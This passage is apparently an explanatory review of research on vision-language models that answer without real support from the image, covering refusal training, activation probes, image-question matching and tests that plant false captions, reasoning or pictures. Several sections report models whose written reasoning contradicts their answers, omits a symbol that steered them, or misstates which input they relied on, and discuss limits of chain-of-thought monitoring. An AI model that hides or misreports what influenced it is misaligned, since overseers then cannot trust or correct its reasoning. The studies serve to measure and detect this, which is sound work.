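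The final version of the first stage, which adjusts the projector, raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6% when used alone. Adding it before the second stage slightly reduced the mirage rate on MMStar, from 7.3% to 5.2%. On a separate set of 500 questions, adding it made almost no difference to the mirage rate (6.0%, compared with 6.1%) and raised refusals of valid images from 22.2% to 29.2%.

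Ahmed and colleagues then varied the examples in the second stage, using those 500 questions:

| Training examples | Blank images | Wrong, same field | Wrong, other field | Valid images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
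| Right, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Right and blank images, plus random wrong ones | 0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% |

The middle three columns give mirage rates. Training only on right images nearly eliminated the model's tendency to object, as one would expect if ordinary training never rewards an objection. However, part of the increase in the mirage rate may come from the answer format. The reference answers are typically about three tokens long, which leaves little room to express doubt, and telling the original model to answer directly raised its overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. OpenAI saw a similar effect of strict formats on GPT-5.2.

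Learning to refuse one kind of input didn't carry over well to others. A model trained to reject blank images still answered questions about nearly all the wrong images, and training models to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images did little to help them refuse invalid ones. But random wrong images worked as well in training as those matched by field.

These results fit the second half of the theory, about missing training examples, much better than the first. The mutual-information argument may still explain why a model comes to rely on wording, but the fix based on it barely worked, while training the model directly to refuse did.

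### Accepting an image and still misdescribing it

There is at least evidence that the image causally affects whether a model refuses. When Ahmed and colleagues heavily blurred the valid images, a model trained only on the second stage refused 74.8% of them, up from 22.2%.

But that decision can rest on a rough impression of the image. If a model is shown a photograph of a street and asked how many boats have their sails down, it can refuse as soon as it detects that there are no boats. If it is shown the right photograph, it can detect boats, attempt an answer, and count four instead of three. TIDE rewards the refusal in the first case and the final answer in the second, but it doesn't reward a true description in either.

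Rough impressions of the image seem to play a large part in the remaining mirages. In run 3 of Qwen, the mirage rate was 1.8% for the wrong images that looked least like the right one and 37.5% for those that looked most like it. Much of this gap reflects differences between fields, because chest X-rays look more alike than street scenes do. The trend within each field was weaker.

Training also did not make Qwen better at reading images on HallusionBench, where it answered 56.2% of the questions correctly before training and 56.7% after run 1. The trained model's answers may also give a grader less to check. In one published example, when asked what type of drink a photograph shows, the original model mentions three bottles of beer, while the trained model answers only "beer".

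### Looking for mirages in the model's activations

Other researchers have left the model unchanged and tried to detect when it is answering without support from the image. In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations (the vectors it computes on the way to its output) and predict whether a response is a mirage. The team concentrated on cases where the image is present, which tests that remove the image cannot cover.

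To label examples for training the probes, the researchers ran each question with and without the image and compared the two responses. They labelled the response with the image mirage-like if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the model said it could not answer when the image was missing. They left out all other cases.

Two texts have "similar words" if their bag-of-words cosine, which compares the words they contain and ignores word order, is above 0.7. "The left lung is clear" and "The right lung is clear" share four of their five words, so their cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. If both responses then answered that there was no pneumonia, the pair would count as a mirage even though the descriptions name different lungs.

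A stricter similarity threshold would not solve the main problem. The labels record whether the image changed the text, which is related to causal reliance on the image but not the same thing. As with the photograph of a ripe banana, a model may use the image and still give the answer it would have guessed, and that answer would be labeled a mirage. Conversely, a model that declines to answer without the image may still ignore the image when it gets one.

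To keep the probes from just learning which topics produce mirages, Ben-Levi and colleagues reworded each question four times and paired a mirage-like response with a non-mirage-like one about the same image. On these pairs, linear probes on the main stream of activations predicted the label correctly 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 71% to 97%.

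The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The activations include those for the response the model wrote, and in every non-mirage-like case the response without the image was an admission that it could not answer. The probe may have learned to recognise that admission. Ben-Levi and colleagues checked whether a simple word-counting classifier could predict the labels, and it scored only 45% to 67%. But the classifier was given only the responses written with the image, so its low score does not rule out this explanation.

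Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage: one in which the model forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there, and one in which it goes directly from the wording to the answer. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the outputs alone, and they have not yet done so from the activations. The idea is based mainly on the probes working better on radiology questions with little text than on questions with long case histories. Ben-Levi and colleagues call it a hypothesis and did not test it by altering the activations.

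Ahmed and colleagues later used the published code to decide when Qwen2.5-VL-7B should refuse. They retrained the probe to predict whether the image was valid, which avoids the doubtful labels. With the probe, the model still produced mirages on 13.1% of invalid images, compared with 6.4% for a model trained with the second stage of TIDE. It also refused more of the valid images (26.8% versus 22.2%). The activations clearly contain some information about whether the image fits. But the probe method was designed to study mirages, not to decide when to refuse, and the comparison came from TIDE's developers.

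### Checking whether the image matches the question

A separate program can also compare the image with the question before the model answers. Miah and colleagues, three of whom also worked on TIDE, built such a check in June 2026 from CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. At each layer of CLIP's image encoder, they compare every patch of the image with the question and average the ten best matches. If the image is relevant, these matches should grow stronger in the later layers. The final score combines four measures:

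score = 0.50 × overall match + 0.25 × late match + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

The gain is the late match minus the early match, and the slope is the trend across all the layers. If the score is too low, the system declines to answer in the model's place. The check needs no access to the model, so it also works with closed models such as GPT-5.4.

Without the check, the 14 models tested had mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. Miah and colleagues divide by all inputs, including the quarter with valid images, so 75% is the worst possible score. When the image was invalid, the models answered 76% to 100% of the time. The check cut the rate to 7.5% of all inputs, or 10% of the invalid ones.

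It also sorted inputs into relevant, irrelevant and blank with 83.5% accuracy. The 16.5% it got wrong consists of the 7.5% that are mirages and 9% that are other errors. If nearly all of those other errors were valid images that the check rejected, it would have rejected about 36% of the valid images, so its low mirage rate would also come with many wrong rejections.

Following the match through the layers seems to add little. In separating relevant images from irrelevant ones, the overall match alone scored 0.824 and the combined score was 0.814, where guessing would give 0.5. When chest X-rays were paired with other chest X-rays, the combined score was 0.497. CLIP can match a question about a chest X-ray to a chest X-ray, but it can't detect whether the X-ray is the right patient's.

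Ahmed and colleagues compared TIDE with an even simpler check, a single match score from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. On their 500 questions, the SigLIP check let through mirages on 6.0% of invalid images, the same rate as a fully trained Qwen. It refused 25.8% of valid questions, compared with 29.2% for the trained model, but the trained model answered more of the valid questions correctly (45.4%, compared with 38.4% with the check). On other models, TIDE usually did better than the SigLIP check at the same rate of false refusals.

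SigLIP could match the mirage rate of a trained model even though it writes no description and is not given the answer. A low mirage rate on invalid images therefore does not guarantee that a model describes valid images correctly. Miah and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own check, which can flag an irrelevant image but cannot verify an answer about a relevant one.

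## Planting false descriptions and false pictures in the reasoning

To test whether a model's answer causally depends on its own description of the image, an experimenter has to change the description and leave the picture alone. A check that compares the image with the question can't show this dependence. The link between valid descriptions and right answers on the picture puzzles can't show it either, since a clear picture could produce both.

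For an image I, a question Q and a right answer a, the effect of swapping a true description d for a false one d′ is:

effect = P(a | I, Q, d) − P(a | I, Q, d′)

Suppose a model gives the right number of boats with a probability of 0.9 after writing "three boats", but only 0.2 after an experimenter changes this to "five boats". The edit lowers the probability by 0.7, and the clarity of the picture can't explain the drop because the picture is the same both times. If the probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will still usually answer correctly, so a single unchanged answer is weak evidence that the description had no influence.

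### Adopting, correcting or ignoring a false statement

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements alongside simple questions about images, such as how many chairs there are or which of two objects is closer to the camera. They picked a wrong option at random and wrote text to support it. In the wrong-caption condition, they put a sentence such as "This is an image with five chairs" before the question. In the wrong-reasoning condition, they put similar false information at the start of the model's chain of thought, and the model had to continue from there.

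They tested five open-weight models that other groups had made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many responses and training favours those that earn a reward. They also tested four closed models from OpenAI and Google. Their published examples include four kinds of response:

| Response | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the false statement | The caption put some shelves closer to the camera than some books. ViGoRL-Spatial described the shelves as closer. | Wrong |
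| Corrects it openly | The caption mentioned two cats. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out that one was a reflection. | Right |
| Ignores it silently | The caption put a cat lower than a boat. VLAA-Thinker described both positions correctly and never mentioned the caption. | Right |
| Repeats it, then answers correctly | The planted reasoning put yellow apples at the top. SpaceR concluded that they were at the top, then answered "bottom right". | Right |

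A wrong answer after a false caption suggests the model relied on the caption, but it might have been wrong anyway, so the evidence comes from comparing accuracy with and without the caption. Most of the open models' right answers looked like VLAA-Thinker's. Ignoring the caption is a valid strategy, as Zhao and colleagues note, but it doesn't show that the model noticed the conflict.

When a model openly corrects a false claim planted in its reasoning, it doesn't always use the image to do so. Vision-R1 was made to begin its reasoning with the claim that a boat was far from some potted plants. It rejected the claim after quoting a written description of the image that it had never been given. In other cases, models based their corrections on general knowledge, such as the fact that kites usually fly high.

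In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly counted four bananas, but the caption falsely stated that there were none. The model's reasoning identified the conflict, treated the caption as a premise of the puzzle, and gave zero as the answer. Because the chain included both the correct count and the reliance on the caption, a reader could see why the answer was wrong.

### How much false text changes the answers

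Both kinds of false text substantially lowered accuracy, though much less for some models than for others. The losses depended on the content of the text, not just its presence. The caption "This is an image." made almost no difference, and a caption with the right answer raised accuracy.

Adding a phrase such as "But I could be wrong" after a false caption restored some of the lost accuracy, while adding one after a correct caption lowered accuracy. If the models had been checking the captions against the picture, a disclaimer should have mattered much less.

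Zhao and colleagues give exact losses for a related task, drawing a box around the object a phrase describes. The test has 9,602 phrases and 2,600 images. The false text put the object on the wrong side of the image. The table shows how much the average overlap with the correct box (IoU) fell, relative to its value without false text.

| Model | Loss after a wrong caption | Loss after wrong reasoning |
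|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (the original model) | 6% | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 11% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 80% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 19% |

SpaceR and Video-R1 lost far more than the original Qwen after a wrong caption, but VLAA-Thinker lost no more, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model easier to mislead. Only some of the losses come from models following the false directions. After wrong reasoning, SpaceR's box moved towards the false side in only 45% of cases. The unusual opening probably disrupted its output in other ways too.

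On the multiple-choice questions, SpaceR resisted false reasoning much better than VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 did, mostly on questions where it had favoured the right option from the start. When a question it still answered correctly after the false opening was paired with one it didn't, SpaceR had given the right option a higher probability on the unaltered version of the first question in 94.5% of pairs, where 50% would be chance. The figure was only 61.1% for VLAA-Thinker and 63.7% for Vision-R1. In both of those models, false reasoning pushed the probability of the right option close to zero.

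SpaceR's answers therefore seem to depend mostly on the image and the question and little on the chain, while the answers of VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 tend to follow the chain. When a model's answer follows its chain, the chain is more useful for understanding the model, but a false statement in it is also more likely to make the answer wrong.

The closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy, and their answers agreed with their chains more often. However, the comparison is uneven for the wrong-reasoning condition, because Zhao and colleagues couldn't write the opening of a closed model's chain and instead prompted the model to begin with the false text.

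### Right answers that contradict the chain

A model can write that a room has one curtain and then correctly choose the option for two. Zhao and colleagues call such a response unfaithful because the conclusion of its reasoning doesn't match its final answer. Reasoning that misdescribes the image and leads to a matching wrong answer still counts as faithful, so the measure doesn't test whether the description is grounded in the image.

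Under wrong captions, roughly 10% to 15% of all outputs were correct but unfaithful, which would be 17% to 25% of the right answers from a model with 60% accuracy. Qwen3-32B, a language model, judged the outputs from the text alone. In a check on 600 outputs from two of the open models, human annotators marked 175 as unfaithful and Qwen3-32B marked 208. If it overcounts by the same proportion under wrong captions, the true range is closer to 8% to 13% of all outputs.

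The 175 cases are 29% of the sample. This rate is higher partly because the sample came from other conditions. A third of the sample had no planted text, and the rest had planted false reasoning, which leads to contradictions more often than false captions do. Contradictions also occurred without any planted text, and the models whose accuracy held up best against false text contradicted themselves most.

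To see how this develops, Zhao and colleagues ran their own reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using questions mainly about spatial relations and counting. The model earned a reward of 0.1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, and 1 if the answer was also right. Accuracy rose during training, but agreement between the chain and the answer often declined, even on ordinary questions. The reward helps explain this decline because it doesn't depend on what the chain contains, so the response about the curtains would earn the full 1.

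In another run, the researchers added true or false captions, or true or false reasoning, to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. The model's accuracy on questions with false captions then came close to its accuracy on unaltered questions, but its accuracy on questions with false reasoning improved less. Agreement between the model's written reasoning and its answers still gradually fell relative to accuracy.

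Rewarding a right answer only when it agreed with the chain of reasoning helped preserve that agreement. But when Zhao and colleagues combined this reward with the added text, the model learned to follow the true captions and reasoning, an easy way to earn the reward, instead of learning to tell true text from false. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, so differences between the training recipes are less certain than the general decline.

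### Replacing the pictures a model reasons with

Some models also enlarge, mark or draw on the image while they reason, and an experimenter can falsify those pictures instead of the text. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,200 problems, from geometry diagrams to scenes with robots. To exclude problems that need no picture, they gave a model the question and a detailed caption without the image, and dropped every problem it solved in at least three of five attempts.

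The tested model can request an edit, such as highlighting an object or drawing a line between two points. A separate image editor makes the edit, and the model continues with both the original and edited pictures available. In the wrong-picture condition, the editor makes a natural-looking change that falsifies something relevant to the problem. In one counting problem, false markers changed o3's answer from 2 to 5.

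The table gives accuracy with the requested edits, then with the false ones:

| Model | All 1,200 problems | 200 problems about 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.6% → 42.3% | 52.5% → 47.5% |
| o3 | 43.8% → 39.3% | 67.5% → 48.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.2% → 53.9% | 77.5% → 64.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.7% → 34.8% | 57.0% → 40.0% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 13.6 percentage points on the 3D scenes, where the model has to find, compare and count objects, but by only about a quarter of a point on the other 1,000 problems. The 3D result is good evidence that some intermediate visual steps affect the answer, even though the model could have gone back to the original image.

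The requested edits brought no comparable benefit, so a model can evidently depend on a picture that doesn't help it. Average accuracy on the 3D scenes was 63.6% with the edits and 63.4% when the models reasoned in text alone. One reason may be that the editor often made the edits badly. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, gave the editor's work an average score of about 0.6 out of 1.

Many of the changes also don't show up in accuracy, which stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another or when a newly right answer offsets a newly wrong one. With false pictures, 33% to 54% of answers changed, depending on the model. Some answers would differ between any two runs, though, so these percentages overstate the pictures' influence.

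GPT-5.4 also rated how clearly each chain used the information in the requested edit. On the 3D scenes, false pictures lowered accuracy by 15.5 points where this rating was highest and by 3.5 points where it was zero. On real-world scenes, they raised accuracy by 0.7 points where the rating was highest. For the 3D problems, but not the real-world ones, a chain that discusses the edited picture is therefore a useful sign that the answer causally relies on that picture.

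Two people reviewed GPT-5.4's judgements of 240 reasoning records. They considered 93% to 97% of its judgements at least partly reasonable, depending on what it was judging. They agreed less about which ones were fully reasonable. One reviewer considered 84% of its ratings of the editor's accuracy fully reasonable, and the other 57%.

That audit covered the judge's ratings. Yan and colleagues separately checked 120 of the false pictures, and only 68 had no failure on any of five criteria, such as looking plausible and falsifying something relevant. Flawed pictures may have diluted the measured effect. On the 68 good ones, right answers fell from 29 to 23, a drop of 8.8 percentage points, but a difference of six answers is too small to give a precise estimate.

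### Asking a model which input decided its answer

Asking a model what it relied on would take much less work than falsifying its inputs. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested whether models answer that question truthfully, using ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

In one task, a model names a film's genres from a poster, a plot summary or both. When it gets only the poster, it answers, predicts what it would answer if it also had the summary, and states whether the poster is enough. The researchers then supply both and check whether the answer changes. Two other tasks present the same mathematical problem as text and as an image, and the fourth splits the six camera views around a car into two sets of three.

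The table gives medians over the ten models and both choices of missing input:

| Task | Answers the model expected to change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Parity of a function (even or odd) | 0% | 7.4% |

On the two mathematical tasks, predicting no change is reasonable because the text and the image contain the same information. The models didn't predict that they would read the two forms differently. On the films, the missing input contained new information, and the models still predicted too little change.

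When a model said its input was not enough, it was usually right. On the film task, restoring the missing input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of those cases. But the models had given this warning for only 13.9% of the film answers that changed.

The models also misjudged whether either input alone would have led to the answers they gave with both. For 48.8% of the films, they indicated that the summary alone would have led to the same answer and the poster alone would not, but this was true of 25.5% when the researchers ran each input separately. For 14.3% of the films, the models indicated that neither input alone would have been enough, but the actual figure was 38.0%.

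Part of the gap comes from the method. A film answer counts as changed if a single genre differs, and a looser rule lowers the rate of changed answers from 70.1% to 62.9%. The prompt also told models that repeating their current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this reminder for two models raised their median expected change on films from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the actual rate. Extended reasoning was off in the main tests, but two small models had nearly the same gap when retested with it on.

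The self-reports did better on the driving questions, whose annotations record which camera view supports the answer. When the reports pointed to a single set of cameras, it was the right set 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% when the set was inferred from the answers the model gave when shown each half of the views. However, Javadov and colleagues caution that a model can name the right view without having based its answer on it. It may be able to work out from the question which camera matters.

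### Symbols that change the code a model writes

Javadov and colleagues asked about inputs that were plainly relevant. In *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues tested an influence that few people would think to ask about. They gave models the standard programming problem of listing the contents of a binary tree in order. A program can do this correctly either by recursion, where a function calls itself, or by iteration, where it repeats steps in a loop.

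The prompt also contained a picture of a simple coloured shape and told the model to choose a method while looking at it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never used recursion in 20 attempts without a picture, but always did when shown a red heart. Random visual noise had no such effect on them, and written captions such as "an image of a pink heart" had little effect on Claude.

Without a picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro used recursion 40% of the time. Tartaglini and colleagues counted a symbol as steering the model if it changed this rate by at least ten percentage points in either direction. In 71.5% of the reasoning traces for these symbols, Gemini dismissed the symbol as irrelevant, often calling it a distraction. Only 3.5% of the traces did not mention the symbol.

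The steering label applies to a symbol, not to each response, so the 71.5% is not the share of traces that were untrue. A cyan spiral raised Gemini's use of recursion by 34 points, to about 74%. Gemini might have chosen recursion anyway in roughly 40 of every 74 recursive solutions, and a trace that dismisses the spiral could be accurate in those cases. The threshold is also so low that, with 20 attempts per symbol and a true rate of 40%, a symbol with no effect would cross it by chance about half the time.

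This problem is smaller in GPT-5.4's results because the model started from zero. Its statements about the symbol were a poor guide to the symbol's effect. It credited the symbol in 50.4% of traces when the symbol steered it, but in 74.7% when the symbol did not. In one case it took a pink X as a sign that recursion was not allowed and chose iteration, which it would have done without the picture.

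When Tartaglini and colleagues inserted the picture without referring to it, some symbols still had strong effects. The largest increases in recursion were 100 points for Claude, 60 for Gemini and 50 for GPT-5.4. None of GPT-5.4's traces mentioned the picture, and 52.3% of Gemini's omitted it. Claude returned no traces in these tests. The traces companies provide may be summaries, so an omission doesn't prove that the full reasoning omitted the symbol.

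### Reading chains of thought to oversee a model

One way to oversee a model is to read its chain of thought, or have another model read it, and look for mistakes or improper influences. In its response about the apples, SpaceR gave the right answer but misdescribed where they were, so someone who relied on the chain would look for them in the wrong place. An overseer can catch such errors by comparing the chain with the answer. In Zhao and colleagues' check, all three annotators agreed on 92.3% of these comparisons.

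Omissions are harder to catch. If GPT-5.4 explains its code with accurate remarks about recursion but doesn't mention the heart, every sentence is true and the reasoning agrees with the answer. The choice of method hardly matters in that experiment, but models increasingly work from screenshots full of icons. Tartaglini and colleagues warn that overseers who rely on written reasoning may miss such influences.

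Text-only models have a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which language models gave plausible explanations that left out the biases behind their answers. They also cite a 2025 study in which Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in prompts and found that reasoning models often used the hints without mentioning them. The problem may be worse with images. Tartaglini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, which found that vision-language models mention influences from an image even less often than influences from text.

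Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* that misleading text influenced models even when the image contained enough evidence. How visible this influence was in the chain of thought varied by type of model, according to Javadov and colleagues' summary of the results.

Explanations still have some value. Javadov and colleagues cite Mayne and colleagues (2026), who found that a language model's explanations help to predict its behaviour on related inputs. A reader can also learn a lot when a model openly admits an influence, as Gemini did when it decided to accept that there were no bananas. Silence about an influence is much weaker evidence that the influence was absent. An overseer can test a suspected influence by removing or changing it and running the model again several times,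 but the chain of thought may not show what to change.

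## Comparing answers with and without written reasoning

Planting false text in a chain of thought can show whether a model uses its written reasoning, but not whether writing it improves the answers. To measure that, researchers ask the same questions twice, telling the model to answer directly one time and to reason first the other. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 12 kinds of task in *Look Light, Think Heavy*.

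### Twelve tasks, answered both ways

Jin, Zhu and colleagues drew 150 to 250 questions from each of 17 datasets, which gave most tasks 200 questions. Six of the tasks mainly test perception and six mainly test reasoning. They tested 14 ordinary models and 8 reasoning models, which have extra training in writing long chains of thought. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025. The table shows the ordinary models' average gain or loss in accuracy, in percentage points, when they reasoned before answering.

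| Perception task | Change | Reasoning task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | −4.8 | Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Drawing a box around an object | −4.6 | Comparing several images | +4.9 |
| Questions needing outside knowledge | −3.3 | Science | +2.9 |
| Mixed questions | +0.5 | Logic puzzles | +1.9 |
| Reading text in images | +0.8 | Spatial relations | +0.6 |
| Resisting false suggestions and illusions | +1.1 | Algorithmic puzzles | +0.2 |

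A drop of 4.8 points on 200 counting questions means that each model got about ten more questions wrong on average. A single model could lose ten by chance, but an average drop of that size across more than a dozen models is less likely to be chance. The counting questions all came from one dataset of artificial scenes, so the result may not hold for photographs. The changes of about one point or less are too small to interpret.

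Jin, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a task such as counting needs no intermediate steps, so writing them can distract the model. In mathematics and science, once the model has read the picture, it can do most of the remaining work in words. When given several images, the models tended to describe each one and then compare the descriptions.

Written reasoning can make an answer worse. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered nine when asked directly how many items were in a picture. When it reasoned first, it wrote a numbered list of seven items, from a purple bicycle to a small blue car, leaving out two objects, and then answered seven. The direct answer may have been a lucky guess, but if it wasn't, the model had visual information that it lost by writing an incomplete description.

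### Evidence that the visual steps are the weak ones

Jin, Zhu and colleagues broke mathematics problems and logic puzzles into smaller questions to find out which steps cause errors. One geometry problem asks for a length y in a drawing of two triangles. The visual question is how the triangles are related (they are similar), and the textual question is to solve (12 − 8)/y = y/8. Models scored about 20 points higher on the textual questions than on the visual ones. Accuracy on the full mathematics problems correlated more strongly with accuracy on the visual questions (0.84) than on the textual questions (0.70), but this difference is weak evidence because it comes from at most 22 models.

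They also divided each chain into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model reconsidered something. Doubts about the reasoning became more common towards the middle of the chain and then fell. Doubts about the image fell from the start, in line with other researchers' measurements of falling attention to the image. When a mosaic covered essential details of the image, the models expressed more doubt of both kinds but still seldom declined to answer.

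These results are good evidence that visual steps are harder for the models than textual ones. They don't fully explain why the models counted worse when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered at once, because a model has to read the picture either way. The prompt may have contributed to the result for the boxes. It required the letter of an option, although there were no options, as well as coordinates in a set format. Both versions of the prompt had this fault, but a longer response gives a model more chances to get the format wrong.

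The results for reasoning models are more mixed. Five open-weight reasoning models averaged between 2.3 points below and 1.6 points above the ordinary models they were built from. Jin, Zhu and colleagues suspect that training mostly on mathematics left other abilities underdeveloped. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged 6.3 points above its ordinary version. It gained 18.0 points on mathematics, 24.7 on algorithmic puzzles and 8.5 on counting, so writing more does not necessarily make a model count worse. It lost 8.3 points on spatial relations.

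### How an average hides the loss

Writing out their reasoning before answering raised the ordinary models' accuracy by an average of 0.5 points across the 12 tasks. This average combines a 1.7-point loss on the perception tasks with a 2.8-point gain on the reasoning tasks.

A benchmark with more reasoning questions would show a larger gain. Suppose a test has 700 mathematics questions and 300 counting questions, and a model that answers directly gets 50% of the first and 70% of the second right. Applying the average changes for those two tasks gives:

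| | Questions | Right when answering directly | Right when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 700 | 350 | 393 |
| Counting | 300 | 210 | 196 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 (56.0%) | 589 (58.9%) |

Asking for reasoning first raises the overall score by almost three points but makes the model worse at counting. If w is the share of mathematics questions, the overall change is 6.1w − 4.8(1 − w), which is positive whenever w is above 44%. A developer who compared the two prompts by overall score would choose the reasoning-first prompt.

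Reporting each task separately would reveal that loss, but it wouldn't reveal the same trade within a single question. Suppose a model must both read a diagram correctly and draw the right conclusion from it to answer a question. When it answers directly, it reads the diagram correctly 90% of the time and then draws the right conclusion 60% of the time, so its accuracy is 0.90 × 0.60 = 54%. When it reasons first, it reads correctly only 85% of the time but then draws the right conclusion 75% of the time, so its accuracy is about 64%. Its score rises by about ten points even though it misreads 15% of diagrams instead of 10%, and evaluators would notice the extra misreadings only by checking its descriptions.

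### What thinking models write more often

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked at the written reasoning itself. They compared ordinary models with "thinking" models, their term for reasoning models. Seven of their 15 models take images: four thinking and three ordinary, all small and open-weight. GPT-4o labelled 7,000 of these seven models' responses to visual puzzles, mathematics problems and college-level questions, noting which behaviours each response contained. For a behaviour b, they define:

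lift(b) = P(right answer | b present) − P(right answer | b absent)

These are some of the results for the responses about images:

| Behaviour | Right when present | Right when absent | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches the strength of the reasoning | 98.8% | 26.7% | +72.2 |
| Recognises what the information can't settle | 93.1% | 31.1% | +62.0 |
| Visual claims are all accurate | 87.8% | 26.9% | +60.9 |
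| Corrects an earlier step | 66.8% | 46.7% | +20.1 |
| Considers alternatives | 54.0% | 53.0% | +1.0 |
| Mentions details of the image | 52.6% | 55.9% | −3.3 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 44.7% | 60.7% | −16.1 |

Mentioning the image is therefore no sign of a right answer, while describing it accurately is a strong one.

The thinking models mostly showed more of the low-lift behaviors. Depending on the benchmark, they corrected themselves in 49% to 55% of responses, compared with 4% to 15% for ordinary models. They expressed uncertainty in 52% to 85%, compared with 7% to 28%, and considered alternatives much more often.

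Nyandwi and colleagues found that thinking models were less likely than ordinary models to neglect the image (36.0% of responses, compared with 47.4%) but more likely to state something false about it (24.7%, compared with 18.0%). On the visual puzzles, thinking models made false visual claims in 37.1% of responses, compared with 24.1% for ordinary models, yet they were more accurate (36.5%, compared with 29.7%). Longer responses probably account for part of the increase in false claims.

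In the published results, thinking models made a false visual claim in 24.7% of their responses and still answered correctly in 20.8% of those, so about 5% of all their responses combined a false claim with a right answer. For ordinary models, about 2% did. These responses made up roughly 9% of the thinking models' right answers and between 4% and 5% of the ordinary models' right answers.

If "valid" means that every visual claim is accurate, 43% of all responses across the seven models had valid descriptions, as did 71% of responses with correct answers. The other 29% of responses with correct answers may not all contain false claims, because some responses mentioned no visual details and GPT-4o may not have labelled those as accurate.

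The labels for visual claims need more caution than the other labels. GPT-4o received the correct answer along with each response, so it may have been more likely to mark a description as wrong when the response's answer was wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues list the question, the correct answer and the response as GPT-4o's inputs, but don't mention the image. They compared GPT-4o's labels with those from other judge models and from people, but only on problems without images.

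Easy questions may also produce both accurate descriptions and right answers. To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model answer each MathVista question eight times and compared its answers within each question. The advantage of well-matched confidence shrank from 72 points to 19 for the thinking version and 34 for the ordinary one. This check did not include accurate visual claims, but their 61-point advantage would probably shrink too. Nyandwi and colleagues stress that lift doesn't establish causation.

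### Yes-or-no questions about mathematical images

Reasoning before answering did help on another kind of visual question. For *Can Reasoning and Image Description Enhance Yes/No Visual Mathematical Understanding?*, Song, Wang and Song (2026) collected 169 yes-or-no questions about diagrams, graphs and similar images, and wrote a negated version of each. The two versions have opposite answers, so a model that always says "yes" gets exactly one question right in each pair.

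When the models were told to reason in writing, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.7% for InternVL3.5-8B, from 77.5% to 81.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 80.2% to 81.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. It fell from 59.2% to 55.6% for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, but that model ignored the instruction and wrote only its answer, so its result is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

The number of whole pairs the models got right rose more clearly. The published percentages allow a full count of the 169 pairs, with the result for direct answers before the arrow and the result for reasoning first after it:

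| Model | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95 → 103 | 41 → 33 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 112 → 125 | 38 → 26 | 19 → 18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 117 → 126 | 37 → 23 | 15 → 20 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 70 → 31 | 60 → 126 | 39 → 12 |

When a model gets exactly one question of a pair right, it has usually given the same answer to two opposite questions. The three models that reasoned made fewer of these contradictions, which accounts for almost all of their net gain. Consistently misreading the diagram would make a model get both questions wrong, and the number of such pairs either hardly changed or rose. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the models' judgements more stable. Their results are consistent with the models reading the diagrams no better than before but handling the wording of the questions more carefully.

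### Deciding from the description alone

*Describe, Don't Decide* also found that wording affected models' answers. The models often described two objects correctly but then answered wrongly when asked whether they matched. Wu and Latecki asked about the same pair twice, once whether the objects had the same colour or material and once whether they differed. On average, the models contradicted themselves on 31.4% of the questions. Two models gave the same direct answer only 66.6% of the time, but their separate descriptions of the objects led to the same conclusion 90.8% of the time.

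Wu and Latecki built a method on these short descriptions, which the model writes without seeing the question. For each option, the method averages the probability implied by the descriptions with the probability from the model's direct answer, then chooses the more likely option.

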